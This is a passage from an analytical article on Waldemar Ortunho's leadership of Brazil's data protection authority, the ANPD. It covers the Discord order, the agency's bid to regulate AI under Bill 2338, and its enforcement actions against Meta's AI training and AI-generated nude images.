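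Ortunho told the magazine Exame that, after Discord, the ANPD could tighten its supervision of up to 37 platforms that year, according to *Efeito Discord* (Neri, 2026). He did not name them, and the ANPD had not yet made a decision. None of the other services had shown the same level of risk as Discord.

The order came during a presidential election campaign, and politicians quickly made it an issue. Romeu Zema, a former governor of Minas Gerais, called it censorship and blamed pressure from Lula's wife, Rosângela "Janja" da Silva. *Zema diz que Discord foi censurado por pressão de Janja* (Maffi, 2026) reported his remarks the next day. At the end of August, *Anabolizada no governo Lula, agência abre nova era de controle das redes* (Panho, 2026) described the ANPD as an agency that had bulked up under Lula. Critics also spoke of its "superpowers".

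In a September interview with the magazine Veja, Ortunho replied that the accusations of censorship came from people who opposed the ANPD's supervision of platforms, and added, "We are a state body" (Motta, 2026, *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por ‘superpoderes’ e defende cerco às redes*). In Brazilian politics, the phrase distinguishes a permanent public institution from the government of the day.

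That reply had some force because he was an unlikely agent for Lula. Critics in 2020 had thought him too close to Bolsonaro. But the board had changed since then, and by the end of 2025 he was the only one of its three original military officers still serving. His point about the critics' motives also doesn't settle the legal question, because people who dislike regulation can still be right that a regulator has gone too far. Pablo Ortellado, a public policy professor at the University of São Paulo, was more cautious. He said in Dall'Agnol (2026), *‘Xerife das redes’, ANPD estreia novo marco de regulação das plataformas*, that the decision was important but that it was too early to judge the ANPD's new role.

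### The end of his term

When Ortunho's term ended in November 2026, Iagê Zendron Miola, another director, became interim director-president. On 27 November he signed an order allowing the ANPD to hire someone from outside the public service to lead its work on data leaks. The job paid R$14,419.69 a month. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*, calculated that this was about half what a private company would typically offer an information security manager. Miola faced the same difficulty Ortunho had described in 2023, of competing for skilled people with employers who could pay more.

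News reports up to early December named no nominee to succeed Ortunho permanently. Lula, re-elected in October, had reason to hurry because the Senate must approve the choice and the right would hold a majority in the next Senate, according to Veja's *Reeleito, Lula poderá indicar nomes para todas as cadeiras de agências reguladoras* (2026). Couto (2026) reported in *Governo quer preencher 33 vagas em órgãos regulatórios* that Senator Randolfe Rodrigues said the government wanted to fill 33 vacancies in regulatory bodies by 17 December. If the ANPD nomination is delayed until the new Senate sits, the dispute over Discord is likely to come up at the hearing.

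## His case for the ANPD as Brazil's AI regulator

On 17 October 2023, Ortunho told a Senate hearing that the ANPD was the "natural" authority to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. The transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), shows that he spent only a few sentences on this in a talk mostly about the ANPD's work and its shortage of staff. The ANPD and one of its directors, Miriam Wimmer, later made the case in more detail. When Ortunho left the ANPD three years after the hearing, Congress had still not decided who would regulate AI.

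### The argument of October 2023

Ortunho said ChatGPT had set off a boom in AI and left everyone concerned about it. He argued that the ANPD is responsible for any technology that involves personal data, including AI. The LGPD already covered automated decisions, for example. He said another authority's work would overlap heavily with the ANPD's and could lead to unwanted conflicts.

The first claim is the strongest, because the LGPD applies to personal data however an organisation handles it. A company that trains a chatbot on its customers' messages is processing personal data, just as it would be if it filed them on paper. But this shows only that the ANPD must regulate some AI. Ortunho's conclusion that it should be the main authority for all AI also depends on the point about overlap, which is more open to dispute.

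He also explained the ANPD's workload that day by the breadth of its remit. Most regulators cover a single sector, such as telecommunications for Anatel and health insurance for ANS, but the ANPD deals with every public body and company, however small, because they all hold personal data. That breadth supports his case too, because AI is spreading through the economy in much the same way and an authority used to working across sectors has some advantage in regulating it.

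Ortunho also raised biometrics and facial recognition, which he said he had often seen in football stadiums. The LGPD classes biometric data as sensitive and sets stricter conditions for using it. He said the ANPD was trying to speed up its work on the subject.

### Automated decisions and a refused loan

Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and that software made alone using their personal data. For example, if a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because of her payment history and address, she can ask the bank to review the refusal and explain the criteria used. If the bank withholds the explanation as a trade secret, the ANPD can audit the software for discrimination.

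The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank could argue that it doesn't apply when an employee signs off on the software's score. The law also doesn't require a person to carry out the review, so the bank can respond to the woman's request by running her data through another program. The version Congress passed in 2018 required human review, but the government removed the requirement by provisional measure, and in 2019 Bolsonaro vetoed an attempt to restore it.

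Ortunho was right that Brazil had already begun to regulate AI through the LGPD. But Article 20 applies after an automated decision has been made, and usually to one complaint at a time. It does not require a bank to test its software before using it on thousands of customers, whereas a general AI law could.

### The ANPD's proposals for Bill 2338

Bill 2338 began with a commission of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022. According to a position paper from the ANPD, the commission heard more than 50 experts and wrote a report of over 900 pages, including a draft law that became the bill in May 2023. One of the commission's members was Wimmer, a director of the ANPD, which later asked to enforce the law. Wimmer's role gave the ANPD expertise on the bill but also made it an interested party.

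In April 2024 Senator Eduardo Gomes presented a new version of the AI bill. Sector regulators such as Anatel and the Central Bank would keep their fields, and one authority, to be chosen later by the government, would coordinate them. The following month the ANPD (2024) endorsed this "hybrid" model and described itself as the most suitable body to lead it, citing its duty to protect a constitutional right and its technical and regulatory experience. ANPD staff wrote the proposals, which therefore show the institution's position rather than Ortunho's own words.

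The ANPD asked for much more than a coordinator's role. Under its proposal, the coordinating authority would consult sector regulators before making rules for their fields, but it alone could impose the new law's sanctions. Its powers over AI would prevail over the related powers of other public bodies, and it would have the final administrative say on what the law meant. In the loan example, the Central Bank would still supervise the bank, and the ANPD would have to hear the Central Bank's views before suspending the lending software, but only the ANPD could punish the bank under the AI law.

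The argument for a single interpreter was that it would keep a citizen's rights from changing completely between one part of the economy and another. That is a real benefit, but a sector regulator could reasonably see the arrangement as subordination.

Some of the other proposals would have strengthened protection against the state and against automated decisions:

- People affected by an AI system would have a right to human intervention or review, which the LGPD lacks.
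- Public bodies would have to assess the impact of a biometric system before using it.
- The coordinating authority would be free of hierarchical control and its directors would have fixed terms, because it would also regulate the government.

The ANPD also wanted to delete a list of high-risk uses, which included credit scoring, recruitment and border control. It preferred general criteria, such as how many people a system affects and whether the harm is reversible, and wanted the regulator to have the power to draw up its own lists. This would make the law easier to update, but a bank that uses credit scoring would be less certain about its duties until the regulator issued a list.

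### The Senate's text and the delay in the Chamber

The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, after it had received almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets different duties for each level.

The approved text named the ANPD as the coordinating authority. *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (Palma, 2025), a legal opinion for Data Privacy Brasil, explained that the ANPD would coordinate the regulators, write general rules that bound them all, and regulate activities that had no regulator of their own. Sector regulators would write the specific rules for their fields. For the refused loan, the ANPD might set the general standard for reviewing automated decisions, while the Central Bank adapted it to lending.

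This gave the ANPD the role it had sought, but not the supremacy. The text lists strengthening the sector regulators' own powers to make rules and impose sanctions among the new system's aims.

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee held twelve meetings between May and September 2025. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) found in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* that the choice between creating a new regulator and strengthening the ANPD and Anatel was still open, even though the Senate's text had named the ANPD.

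In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their version and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July, Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). News reports up to early December recorded no vote. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill must go back to the Senate.

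Deputies have meanwhile advanced narrower bills. In June a Chamber committee approved one that included a right to human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The same committee approved Bill 6706 of 2025, which states that data protection rules also apply to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. If Ortunho's reading of the LGPD is correct, the second bill mostly confirms existing law, but it would still make it harder for companies to contest that the rules cover AI systems' data.

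### AI cases under the existing law

The ANPD acted on AI while Bill 2338 was still pending. On 26 June 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on users' information. Six days later the ANPD's board suspended the new policy through a preventive measure, an urgent order that stops a use of data before the case is decided. Congresso em Foco reported that the board cited an imminent risk of serious harm and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day Meta disobeyed. The order to stop mattered more than the fine, which would have taken 1,000 days to reach the LGPD's R$50 million limit for one infraction.

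Meta called the decision a setback for innovation that would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians. Wimmer, who explained the measure to journalists, replied that the ANPD did not want to prevent innovation, but that innovation could not come "at any cost". She said a specific AI law could be an important step, and that the ANPD could enforce it because AI was so close to data protection. The ANPD lifted the suspension at the end of August 2024, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to refuse.

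The case supports Ortunho's first claim well. The ANPD regulated training data, a central part of AI development, under a law that Congress had passed four years before ChatGPT appeared. But the order only restricted what data Meta could use to train its models, and set no standards for the models' accuracy or safety.

In early 2026, the ANPD, the national consumer secretariat and federal prosecutors jointly took a preventive measure against a social network that was using AI to produce "nudified" images of women and other synthetic content. Victor Oliveira Fernandes, the justice ministry's secretary for digital rights, described the case at a Senate session in August (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2026).

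In 2023 a senator had asked Ortunho where people should turn if someone exposed their intimate photographs. He answered that Spain's data protection authority could have such photographs taken down at once, but that in Brazil this was a matter for the courts. The later case was different because a company's own service was creating the images. A picture of an identifiable woman is personal data, and altering it is a form of processing. Even so, the ANPD had moved closer to the role Ortunho had described for the Spanish authority.

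The ANPD also planned in 2026 to check AI tools such as ChatGPT. Fernandes said it had recently addressed the use of biometrics in football stadiums and in state schools, which were using them to record attendance. Ortunho had raised the issue of biometrics in stadiums almost three years earlier.

The ANPD was slower to make general rules. It consulted the public on AI and the review of automated decisions, but had not issued final rules when Ortunho left. In its reply to the consultation, the technology industry association Brasscom (2025) urged the ANPD to distinguish between complex systems, AI systems and AI models before regulating any of them. The request was reasonable, because an automated decision may involve little that anyone would call AI, as when a bank uses a simple fixed formula to refuse a loan.

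In 2026 the ANPD's advisory council, the CNPD, included AI and biometrics among the topics it proposed for the next regulatory agenda. Under the ANPD's *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028*, a draft in Ortunho's name, rules go through an impact analysis and public consultation before the board approves them, so his successors will decide much of how Article 20 works in practice.

Ortunho spoke just before Fernandes at the August session. Without naming AI, he said that Brazil had made a clear choice: "innovation and fundamental rights are not opposing values." He added that technology, economic development and the protection of people should advance together. He had made a similar argument at his confirmation hearing in 2020. This general aim is hard to disagree with, but it offers a regulator no guidance when innovation and rights conflict, as Meta believed they did in 2024.

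### Objections and replies

Critics in the Chamber's debate argued that most uses of AI don't involve personal data, the ANPD's speciality. For example, if software that monitors a dam misreads the sensors, people downstream could die, and knowledge of privacy law would do little to prevent it. AI developers can also infringe copyright without using anyone's personal data. *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (Senado Notícias, 2026) reports on a Senate debate about journalism and authors' rights.

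According to LGPD Brasil, a speaker at a Senate hearing replied that many of the bill's high-risk uses do involve personal data and that the line between personal and other data is fluid. The April 2024 version supports this, since twelve of its fourteen high-risk uses would normally depend on information about people, among them recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. The clearest exceptions are critical infrastructure and self-driving vehicles. Gomes also said at the August 2026 session that algorithms can estimate a person's health, finances and psychological profile from a handful of clicks.

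So the critics may be right about most AI, and the ANPD's supporters about most of the AI that the bill treats as dangerous. But data protection isn't the main issue in every such case. A diagnostic program uses patients' records, but its worst failure is a wrong diagnosis, which a health regulator is better placed to judge.

Limited capacity is a harder problem for Ortunho's case. When he testified that the ANPD was the natural AI authority, he also complained of having too few inspectors. The staff later grew, but so did the ANPD's duties. Anticipating the strain, the ANPD made proposals in 2024 that would have let it handle complaints in groups, so that the public did not expect an organisation the size of the courts.

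Supporters can answer that a new authority would also start short of staff, as the ANPD did in 2020, and that sector regulators would do much of the work. That answer is convincing for banking or telecommunications, but less so for the many businesses with no sector regulator, which the Senate's text would leave to the ANPD.

Some critics would give the sector regulators the leading role. Under one proposal in the Chamber, these regulators would elect one of themselves as coordinator every two years, and ministries such as Labour, Culture and the Environment would regulate AI in fields without an agency. Even this proposal required the agencies and ministries to be trained first. Ministries also answer to the government of the day, which makes them poor judges of the state's own AI systems.

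Palma rejected both a dominant "super agency" and a system with no permanent centre. She argued that no single body could know enough about dams, clinical tests and road traffic, and that companies might capture one that tried to regulate all these fields. But the regulators would need a dedicated coordinator without hierarchical power over them. She suggested a shared rule-making agenda, joint decisions and a procedure for resolving disputes. Her proposal supports Ortunho's choice of the ANPD as coordinator, but not the ANPD's request for powers that would override those of other regulators.

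His warning about overlap also gives his case less support than it needed, because Brazil will have several digital regulators in any case. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a bill making a new unit of Cade, the competition authority, responsible for competition in digital markets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The ANPD had already worked with Cade, consumer officials and federal prosecutors on WhatsApp in 2021, and with consumer officials and federal prosecutors on the synthetic images. In both cases public bodies with overlapping duties acted together without any of them needing the power to overrule the others.
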